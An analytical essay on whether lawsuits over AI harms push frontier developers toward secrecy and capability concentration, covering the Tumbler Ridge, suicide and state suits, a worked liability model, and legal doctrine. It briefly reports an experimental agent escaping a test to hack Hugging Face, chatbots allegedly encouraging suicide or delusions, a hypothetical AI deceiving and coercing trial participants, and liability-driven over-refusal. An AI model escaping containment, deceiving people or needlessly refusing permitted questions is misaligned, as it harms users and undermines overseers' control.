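# Whether lawsuits over AI harms make frontier developers more secretive and concentrate capability in a few firms

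## The claim and the lawsuits behind it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX Super Intelligence. By the end of 2026, bereaved families, survivors of mass shootings, several American states, a Canadian province and a coalition of nonprofits had sued one or more of these companies in American courts over harms or dangers they attribute to AI systems. Many of the plaintiffs want compensation, and some want a judge to stop the companies from building anything more powerful than they already have.

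One objection to this litigation is that it could shift power away from the public it is meant to protect. On this view, if every release of a powerful model carries a risk of lawsuits, developers will release less and tell the public less, and the strongest systems will stay with the few firms rich enough to build their own. There are serious counterarguments. Lawsuits force companies to hand over records they would rather keep private. Withholding a model also does not prevent a suit. For example, NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an experimental agent that escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. And the cost of capital and computing power may have limited the number of frontier developers before any of these plaintiffs went to court.

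### Four links in a chain

The objection is a causal claim, and it needs four things to be true:

1. Lawsuits raise the cost that a developer expects to bear when it releases a powerful model.
2. Developers respond by withholding access to the model, its weights, or information about it.
3. What they withhold stays with the companies able to build it themselves.
4. Those companies are few, and they become fewer.

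The number of lawsuits filed is poor evidence for the first link in the argument. Better evidence would be how much developers pay in judgments, settlements, legal fees and insurance. Even these costs support the argument only if they depend on release, because a company that would face the same suit whether it sold a model or kept it in-house saves no money by withholding it.

If the second link holds, developers with more legal exposure should hold back more than similar developers with less, and they should start doing so after their exposure rises. But a company may keep a model private for other reasons, such as fear of misuse, protection of trade secrets, or because selling access may earn more than giving the model away. It can also respond to a suit by adding warnings, excluding children or filtering what the model says, while leaving the model as widely available as before.

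The third link depends on how quickly capability leaks to outsiders. They may get an equivalent model from a rival that publishes one, work out the method themselves, or hire people who know it. Withholding a model does little to keep capability in a few hands if outsiders match it within three months, but a great deal if they need several years.

The last link combines a fact about the present with a forecast. Concentration can mean the largest few firms' share of capability, computing power or sales, and one can rise without the others. On any of these measures, withholding would have to push the share higher than the price of chips and data centres would have raised it anyway.

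Someone who gives each of the four links a 75 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should multiply those probabilities and give the whole chain about 32 per cent. Each link can also hold in part, so it is often more useful to ask how large an effect is than whether it exists.

### What a developer can withhold

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. With open weights, the developer publishes these numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights private and the public uses the model through the developer's servers, which is how OpenAI offers its chatbot, ChatGPT. With restricted access, only customers or partners the developer has chosen may use the model or its strongest functions. With internal deployment,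 only the developer tests and uses the model.

"Secrecy" can mean three things. A company can withhold access, so that nobody outside it can use the model. It can withhold the weights, so that nobody outside can hold a copy. It can also withhold information about how it built and tested the model and how the model failed.

Developers can share one thing about a model while withholding another. ChatGPT's users have access to the model but not its weights. A company could publish a long report on its tests of a model that outsiders cannot use, and another could release a model's weights without disclosing the training data. Legal pressure might increase one kind of withholding and reduce another. Copyright suits, for instance, bear most directly on information about training data. Evidence that developers have stopped publishing weights would not show that they disclose less about accidents.

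### The legal claims

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused an injury. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care.

Whether lawsuits make developers more secretive depends partly on whether courts apply strict liability or require proof of negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, considers American courts unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is no settled standard for reasonable AI safety practice. If Calo is right, a developer can reduce its exposure by taking more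 care, and has less need to withhold the model. But without a settled standard, a cautious company cannot be sure how much care is enough, so it may still have reason to withhold the model.

Product liability law holds sellers responsible for defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Suits over chatbots focus on design and warnings. The plaintiffs argue that the company built the system to behave dangerously, or sold it without telling users what it might do. Litigants in American courts dispute whether a chatbot is a product, as opposed to a service or a form of speech. Axios notes that a European Union directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

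A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as clean water or passable roads. Governments bring most of these claims and typically ask for a court order to end the interference or money to remedy it.

Unfair-competition and consumer-protection statutes forbid deceptive or unlawful business practices. California's version, section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, relies largely on other laws, so a business practice that breaks one of them can also count as unfair competition. A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property, and can win an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or the return of money, but not damages.

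### Suits for compensation

Except where a company has conceded a fact, what the plaintiffs say in the cases below is allegation that no trial has tested.

In one of the early cases, a Florida family sued Google and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after a 14-year-old boy who had used a chatbot heavily died by suicide. According to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, the companies settled in January 2026. A settlement costs the defendant something, but it leaves open whether a court would have found the defendant liable. Later in 2026, a father sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then to kill himself. Google replied that it designs its chatbots not to encourage self-harm and that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times.

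OpenAI faces the largest group of these lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* includes the case of Matt and Maria Raine, who sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They say ChatGPT validated his most destructive thoughts. By November 2025, four wrongful-death suits were pending against the company. Another suit concerns a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In a case filed in San Francisco in 2026, James Gates claims the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal charges against her in April for lack of evidence, which suggests how hard it can be to establish the facts in such cases.

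Causation is a recurring difficulty because a person performed the final act. In response to the Raines, OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and tried to get around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company has since added parental alerts. It is also fighting suits over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect what the accused gunman was telling it or was not designed to recognise such a threat. In late November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the amended versions of these suits, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

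The largest group of lawsuits arises from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school. Victims' families filed seven suits in California in April, and survivors filed 30 more in the first days of September, according to The New York Times (2026). David Eby, British Columbia's premier at the time, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

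OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, that she opened a second one, or that it did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not telling them. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports OpenAI's explanation that it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it suspended the account, and that it would have made a report under guidelines it adopted afterwards. The plaintiffs say the failure to tell the police was negligent. Common-law courts have generally been slow to impose a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, so the plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that OpenAI had such a duty than that it was careless.

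British Columbia brought its own suit, jointly with the local school district, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and supplying a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers judged the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral to the authorities, but the company's leadership declined. Its demands include the cost of the emergency response and a replacement school, punitive damages, and changes to ChatGPT, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The federal and provincial governments have each committed 100 million dollars to rebuilding.

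Much of the dispute so far has been over where to hold the trials. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the families' cases in favour of courts in British Columbia. It argued that the witnesses are in the province and that the cases depend on local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. British Columbia answered in November, in its own suit, that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. A Canadian court would probably award much less, as Gulf News points out, so moving the cases there would reduce the expected cost on which the first link depends.

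Two developments late in the year left the merits undecided. A federal judge refused to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed and set their release for 8 December 2026, with redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. British Columbia also changed government, and the outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, publicly called on the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue the province's suit, CityNews reported on 19 November in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

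### Suits for an order

A developer that expects to pay damages can still release a model if the revenue seems worth the risk, or it can spend money to make the harm less likely. An injunction against development takes that choice away. Several plaintiffs ask for both remedies, which may have quite different effects on the chain from lawsuits to secrecy and concentration, so each remedy has to be classified separately.

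The American states have relied heavily on consumer law. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), they allege that OpenAI advertised its chatbot as safe although the design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to the Czech public news channel ČT24, relaying an Associated Press report. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of creating models that it cannot control. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. Because the cases are in eight court systems, the company could face conflicting rulings on the same design.

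Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the Florida State University gunman's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction.

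WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists all the orders Florida's attorney general wants, most of which concern how OpenAI sells ChatGPT. The company would have to stop offering the chatbot to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without notice, overstating the chatbot's safety or human qualities, and letting it prolong conversations to hold users' attention. The exception is an order that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval.

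That last request fits the secrecy claim badly, because a developer cannot escape a rule about development by keeping the model in-house, and a system of outside approval would presumably require OpenAI to show an unreleased model to outsiders. It is doubtful how far a Florida judge could enforce such a rule. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the statute behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", which would not seem to reach work done elsewhere. Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident of additional safeguards. The judge had not yet decided when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* appeared.

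The broadest request came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court. They argue that the companies' executives have said for years that their models pose catastrophic risks, yet the companies keep building systems they admit they cannot reliably control (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

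The nonprofits are suing under section 17200. They contend that the companies' conduct violates California's public policy on the safe development of frontier AI, its public nuisance law and its protections against unauthorised access to computers. Among the practices they call unlawful is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on these claims and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on an unsigned blog about AI failures. The plaintiffs cite real incidents, but the catastrophe they want to prevent has not happened. They will still have to show a present violation and a loss of their own, which looks harder than proving a claim over a death.

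If the plaintiffs succeeded, the effect on concentration would be hard to predict. It would not come from increased secrecy, because the order would cover unreleased models as well as those on sale. The five defendants would have to stay at their present level while other developers carried on, so their lead would shrink. But newcomers might expect the same plaintiffs to sue them once they caught up. If that kept them from trying, the order would preserve the defendants' lead.

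## How expected liability changes the choice of how to release a model

Unlike an injunction, the prospect of damages leaves a developer free to decide what to do with a finished model. Simple arithmetic shows when that prospect would lead the developer to withhold the model, and whether withholding it would leave the public better off.

### The decision rule

Suppose a firm can publish a model's weights, sell hosted access, or use the model only internally. Each option gives the firm a private gain, V, which is revenue, faster research and anything else it values, minus costs. Each option also carries an expected harm to other people, H, which is the probability of an accident or misuse multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a 3 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000.

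The firm will rarely pay for all of that harm, because some victims never sue, some cannot prove their case, and some settle for less than they lost. Let λ be the share of H that the firm expects to pay. A firm that cares only about money picks the option with the highest V − λH.

The net value of a release to society is V + E − H. This subtracts all the harm, H, whoever pays for it, and adds the externalised benefit, E, which is the gain to others that the firm cannot charge for. For example, if a hospital adapts a free model to diagnose rare diseases, the patients benefit and the developer earns nothing.

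The following numbers are invented, in millions of dollars:

| | V | H | E | Firm's payoff at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.6 | At λ = 1 | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 120 | 60 | 200 | 120 | 84 | 60 | 260 |
| Hosted access | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 160 |
| Internal deployment | 70 | 15 | 0 | 70 | 61 | 55 | 55 |

With no liability, the firm publishes the weights. Above λ = 0.5, it switches to hosted access. The switch reduces expected harm by 40, but the firm earns 20 less and the public loses 120 of externalised benefit, so society loses 100.

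The firm never chooses internal deployment. Hosted access earns 30 more and causes only 5 more in expected harm, so internal deployment would be more profitable only if λ exceeded 6. λ can rise above 1 if courts award more than the victims lost, but at λ = 5 the firm would break even on hosted access and lose money on internal deployment, so at any higher λ it would abandon the model. Even a complete exemption for internal deployment would not change the choice, since the firm would earn 70 from internal deployment and 80 from hosted access at full liability. With these numbers, liability leads the firm to withhold the weights but still offer hosted access.

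### When the result changes

Suppose the expected harm of open weights is 200 instead of 60, perhaps because the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Open weights are then worth 120 to society and hosted access is worth 160. A firm that nobody can sue would still publish the weights, because it earns 20 more by doing so. Once λ passes about 0.11, the firm switches to hosted access, which this time is the better choice for society.

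At full liability, the firm gives up open weights if their expected harm exceeds 40. Society is better off with hosted access only if that harm exceeds 160. Full liability therefore leads to the wrong choice only when the harm is between 40 and 160. The difference of 120 is the extra externalised benefit of open weights. At the original level of harm, switching to hosted access would be right if the externalised benefit of open weights were 90 instead of 200, because open weights would then be worth 150 to society, which is less than hosted access.

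The firm retreats to internal deployment only under different assumptions. Hosted access might be much more dangerous than in the table. If the expected harm is 100 for open weights and 60 for hosted access, the firm switches to hosted access at λ = 0.5 and to internal deployment at about λ = 0.67. Internal deployment is then worth 55 to society, compared with 120 for hosted access and 220 for open weights. Alternatively, the model might be nearly as profitable in-house as on sale, perhaps because it speeds up the firm's own research. If internal deployment earns 96 instead of 70, the firm prefers it above λ = 0.8.

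The example also assumes that publishing the weights is the most profitable option. If publishing them earned the firm only 90, it would choose hosted access even at λ = 0.

Suppose the firm can also spend 10 to make the safeguards in a downloaded copy hard to remove, which cuts the expected harm of open weights from 60 to 25. It will spend the money once λ passes about 0.29. After that it has no reason to switch to hosted access, because even at full liability open weights earn 85 and hosted access earns 80. Liability has raised the value of open weights to society by 25, to 285, without leading the firm to withhold them. Whether liability makes developers more secretive therefore depends a good deal on how cheaply they can make an open model safer.

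### Care levels and activity levels

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell distinguishes between how carefully people do something (the level of care) and how much of it they do (the level of activity). The two main liability rules, strict liability and negligence, affect them differently.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) describes a driver who spends $50 worth of effort on care and still causes $70 of expected harm on each trip, so each trip costs society $120. Under strict liability, the driver bears the whole cost and goes only if the trip is worth more than $120. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for accidents, and so would take a trip worth $90 even though it costs society $120.

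Negligence is better at encouraging care. If a blasting company can prevent $5,000 of expected harm with a $1,000 safety barrier, a court will probably find it careless for not building one, so both negligence and strict liability give the company a reason to build it. But a court can enforce only the precautions it can observe and assess. It may be able to establish how fast a driver was going, but not how often he checked his mirrors. Under strict liability the court doesn't need to know, because the driver pays for the harm anyway and so has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

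Shavell recognises that negligence has an advantage too, because victims bear their own losses when the injurer was careful and so have more reason to protect themselves. He thinks this usually matters less, since people already have strong reasons to avoid serious injury. It would matter very little for someone infected with a virus that a stranger had made with an AI model.

In Shavell's example the driver gets all the benefit of the trip. Suppose he is also taking medicine to a neighbour, who gains $60 and pays nothing. The trip is now worth $150 and should go ahead, but under strict liability the driver stays at home, because his own $90 does not cover the $120. Under negligence he goes, because he does not have to pay for the harm, which offsets his not being paid for the neighbour's benefit. But the harm can be much larger than that benefit, so negligence can still permit far too much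 of a dangerous activity.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to face strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers impose risks on the public without bearing the cost, and that making them pay would give them a reason to reduce those risks. (Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation.) He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

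Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts consider how carefully someone did something, but not whether they should have done it. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver needed an SUV instead of a smaller car. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer left out an available safeguard, but not whether it should have trained and released the model at all when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He also thinks negligence gives developers little reason to invent better safeguards, since they can avoid liability by using established ones.

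American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must be highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, given the computing power it requires, so the dispute would be about the danger. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts are reluctant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and that they rarely hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. The second point would be a particular obstacle in suits over open weights.

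A legislature could decide by statute whether strict liability applies to frontier models. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would classify developing, training and releasing these models as abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Because it covers development and training as well as release, it would also apply to models kept in-house.

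In the worked example, strict liability means λ = 1, provided that victims can prove what caused their losses and the firm can pay. The firm then chooses hosted access whether the expected harm of open weights is 60 or 200. That is the right choice when the harm is 200, but when it is 60, it leaves society 100 worse off.

### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, makes this problem central to a 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause although they receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to break into cryptocurrency wallets. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft but could not collect everything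 the honest students gained.

The same incentive affects what a model will do for its users. If a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine, it has a reason to make the model refuse such questions far too often. The worked example leaves out this kind of withholding, in which the public can still use the model but loses access to some of its abilities. Strict liability might also push developers from consumers towards business customers, who bring less legal risk.

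Weil and Shavell would both keep strict liability and use subsidies to reward externalised benefits. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. He thinks externalised benefits justify shielding developers from liability only if liability would destroy more benefit than the harm it prevents and the government has no better way to reward that benefit. The first condition holds in the worked example when the expected harm of open weights is 60, because switching to hosted access prevents 40 of harm but destroys 120 of externalised benefit.

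The second condition is harder to judge. A subsidy for AI in general would not help, because it would add the same sum to every option and leave the firm's ranking of them unchanged. At full liability, the firm would publish the weights only if that earned it at least 20 more in subsidies than hosted access. Ramakrishnan argues that subsidies would have to be even more specific, because a developer decides how its model should respond to countless kinds of request. He doubts that any legislature could design or run such a scheme. He may well be right about individual requests, but a grant for publishing weights would be much simpler.

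A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated software is a less clear case. Publishing a model with hacking skills may also benefit society, because defenders can use it too. The reply seems weaker for pathogens, where it is hard to see a comparable public benefit from open access.

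### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. He quotes a 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases the developer missed no precaution, so a court would have nothing to call careless. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model at all can be careless when the remaining danger is too great.

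Some precedents support Ramakrishnan's argument. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case from 1951, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. None said that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he suspects that a jury would react badly to that argument.

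The precedents show that a court can find a company at fault for selling a product at all, but the Pennsylvania rule is hard to meet. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to use is quite different from a model that helps most of its users and enables a few to do great damage. The arguments AI companies have made so far are also weak evidence, because their lawyers had an easier defence available.

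The disagreement may matter less for the choice between open weights and hosted access. Because hosted access is an established practice, a plaintiff could argue that it was an available safeguard that a reasonable company would have used. Weil expects courts to consider this sort of argument, though they might still refuse, as they refuse to ask why a driver chose an SUV. Weil's objection is stronger when every form of release is dangerous and the only safe choice is not to build the model.

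The table below shows what the firm in the worked example would do under each rule, assuming the firm can pay any judgment and takes every precaution the courts require.

| Liability rule | Harm of open weights is 60 (society prefers open weights) | Harm of open weights is 200 (society prefers hosted access) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Hosted access | Hosted access |
| Negligence, if courts consider only precautions | Open weights | Open weights |
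| Negligence, if courts also judge the release and count externalised benefits | Open weights | Hosted access |
| Strict liability with an extra subsidy of 20 to 160 for open weights | Open weights | Hosted access |

Ramakrishnan's version of negligence gives the right answer in both columns, but so does strict liability with a suitable subsidy. Under negligence, a court would have to count at least 20 of the extra externalised benefit of open weights to excuse the firm in the first case, and put that benefit below 160 to find it negligent in the second. The subsidy has to fall within the same range. In both systems, either a legislature before the release or a court after an accident has to estimate roughly how much strangers gain from open weights.

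A jury would probably not make that estimate well. Ramakrishnan notes that judges give juries broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do. Jurors who have just heard from a bereaved family may give little weight to small gains spread over millions of people. If they give those gains no weight, the firm will choose hosted access, as it would under strict liability. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges screen such claims closely and dismiss many early, for example by ruling that the developer owed the plaintiff no duty.

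Uncertainty about the standard of care can have a similar effect. Suppose the firm is sure that a court would not find hosted access negligent but thinks it might find releasing open weights negligent. The firm will switch to hosted access if it puts the chance of that finding above one in three. A negligence rule could therefore discourage open release nearly as much as strict liability, at least until courts had decided enough cases for developers to know what to expect.

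Strict liability could sometimes favour open weights. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove which downloaded model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep records. If the firm in the example expected to pay for all the harm from hosted access but less than two-thirds of the harm from open weights, it would publish the weights. Under negligence, it would also have to consider the risk that a court would find the riskier form of release careless.

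### Punitive damages for near misses

No liability rule can make a firm pay more than it has, so ordinary damages give it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Suppose that disasters of that size account for 190 of the 200 in expected harm from open weights. Even under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay only about 10, and it would publish the weights.

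Weil proposes to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay each participant a further $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost.

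Current law makes this difficult. American courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem earlier, when they know less.

The method also depends on smaller accidents that give warning of larger ones. If only one in four equally risky systems caused such an accident first, a developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts made each award four times larger. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well if these accidents were unlikely. Chen and Hua's theoretical model in *The Economic Journal* partly supports the proposal. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can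 benefit society even if it reduces research. But when developers can direct research at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation may do better.

In the worked example, punitive damages that covered the whole risk would lead the firm to choose hosted access whether the expected harm of open weights is 200 or 60. That is the right result at 200 but the wrong one at 60, because the damages make the firm pay for more of the harm without rewarding it for the externalised benefit.

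Open weights can also cause harm for which no court would award damages. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing to release a dangerous system. No court would hold Meta responsible for the resulting harm, so λ for that part of the harm is zero under any liability rule. Weil prefers liability, but for this reason he thinks open release may need direct regulation.

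## Which forms of access expose a developer to suits

The share of the harm that a firm expects to pay for, λ, varies with the form of access, which affects who gets hurt, which claims they can bring and which defenses the developer has. The worked example mostly used a single value of λ for every form of access.

### Hosted access

Most of the suits for compensation so far concern hosted chatbots. The victims are either users, as in the suicide cases, or people whom a user attacked, as in Tumbler Ridge. Both can claim negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and users can also claim that the company deceived them about what it was selling.

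The most detailed ruling on these claims came in the Florida suit over the death of a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer. He had talked for about ten months with chatbots on Character.AI, mainly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (which runs the app), its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the main claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a valid claim.

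The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. The court held that it was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check and the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and typing "uhm". Later courts may struggle with this distinction, because a language model's design shows mainly in what it writes.

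For her negligence claim, Garcia also had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it had custody of the person, and she conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of him. The court still found a duty, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers would find it hard to deny having such control.

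The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, agrees that courts have long dismissed suits that blame media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The court let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

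A fuller argument might succeed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises that the court limited its ruling to "this stage" of the case. The free-speech group FIRE, in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the court's analysis cursory and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. A company that loses the argument early may therefore have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before a higher court considers it, which gives the company a reason to settle.

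Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's suit and those of several other families in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no court decided whether the chatbots' output is protected speech, whether the app was defective, or whether it caused the death. Other judges may follow the 2025 ruling but are not bound by it.

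The case also offers little guidance on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, because the defendants relied mainly on other arguments. According to a survey for defence lawyers that Mondaq published in January 2026, courts have applied the statute to bar claims that treat a social media platform as the publisher of its users' posts, but plaintiffs can still sue over the platform's own design. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer seems to have a weaker defence than a social network.

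Even if these defences fail, plaintiffs have to prove that a particular feature of the chatbot caused the harm. According to the same survey, companies are likely to blame existing mental illness, other pressures in the victim's life, or users who got around the safeguards. If a negligence claim alleges that a company tested its chatbot too little, Ramakrishnan explains, the plaintiff also has to show that proper testing would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this may be difficult because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace the cause of an injury through their inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. For example, they may presume that a person would have heeded a warning if the company had given one.

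Contracts give limited protection to a developer that hosts its model. Terms of service may restrict what an adult user can claim, but courts are often reluctant to enforce such terms against children, and the terms do not bind a stranger whom the user attacks.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights adds to the ways it can hurt people. Anyone with modest technical skill can retrain a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix faults it later discovers in downloaded copies. People whom a criminal attacks with a modified copy could sue the developer for negligence, as could customers harmed by a product that another company built on the model.

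Product liability generally covers only commercial distribution, so people harmed by a model that was given away may not be able to use it. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies when a company gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells. It almost certainly does not apply if the company had no commercial motive.

One part of the Florida district court's ruling bears on open weights, although the case concerned a hosted app. Garcia claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a component of Character.AI. The court said this claim would fail if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to Google's published technology. The claim survived because Garcia alleged that the app was built on a model first developed at Google and could not have run without Google's cloud computing.

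This offers open-weight developers only limited reassurance. Publishing weights is different from publishing research, because a product built on an open model contains the model itself. Under the rule the court applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. A developer that publishes a sound model and has no further involvement seems safe on both grounds, but one that publishes a defective model does not.

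Modification by others is a stronger defence here than for hosted access. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay, unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification. But he thinks courts may need to limit developers' duty of care, because nobody can foresee or insure against everything people might do with such a versatile model.

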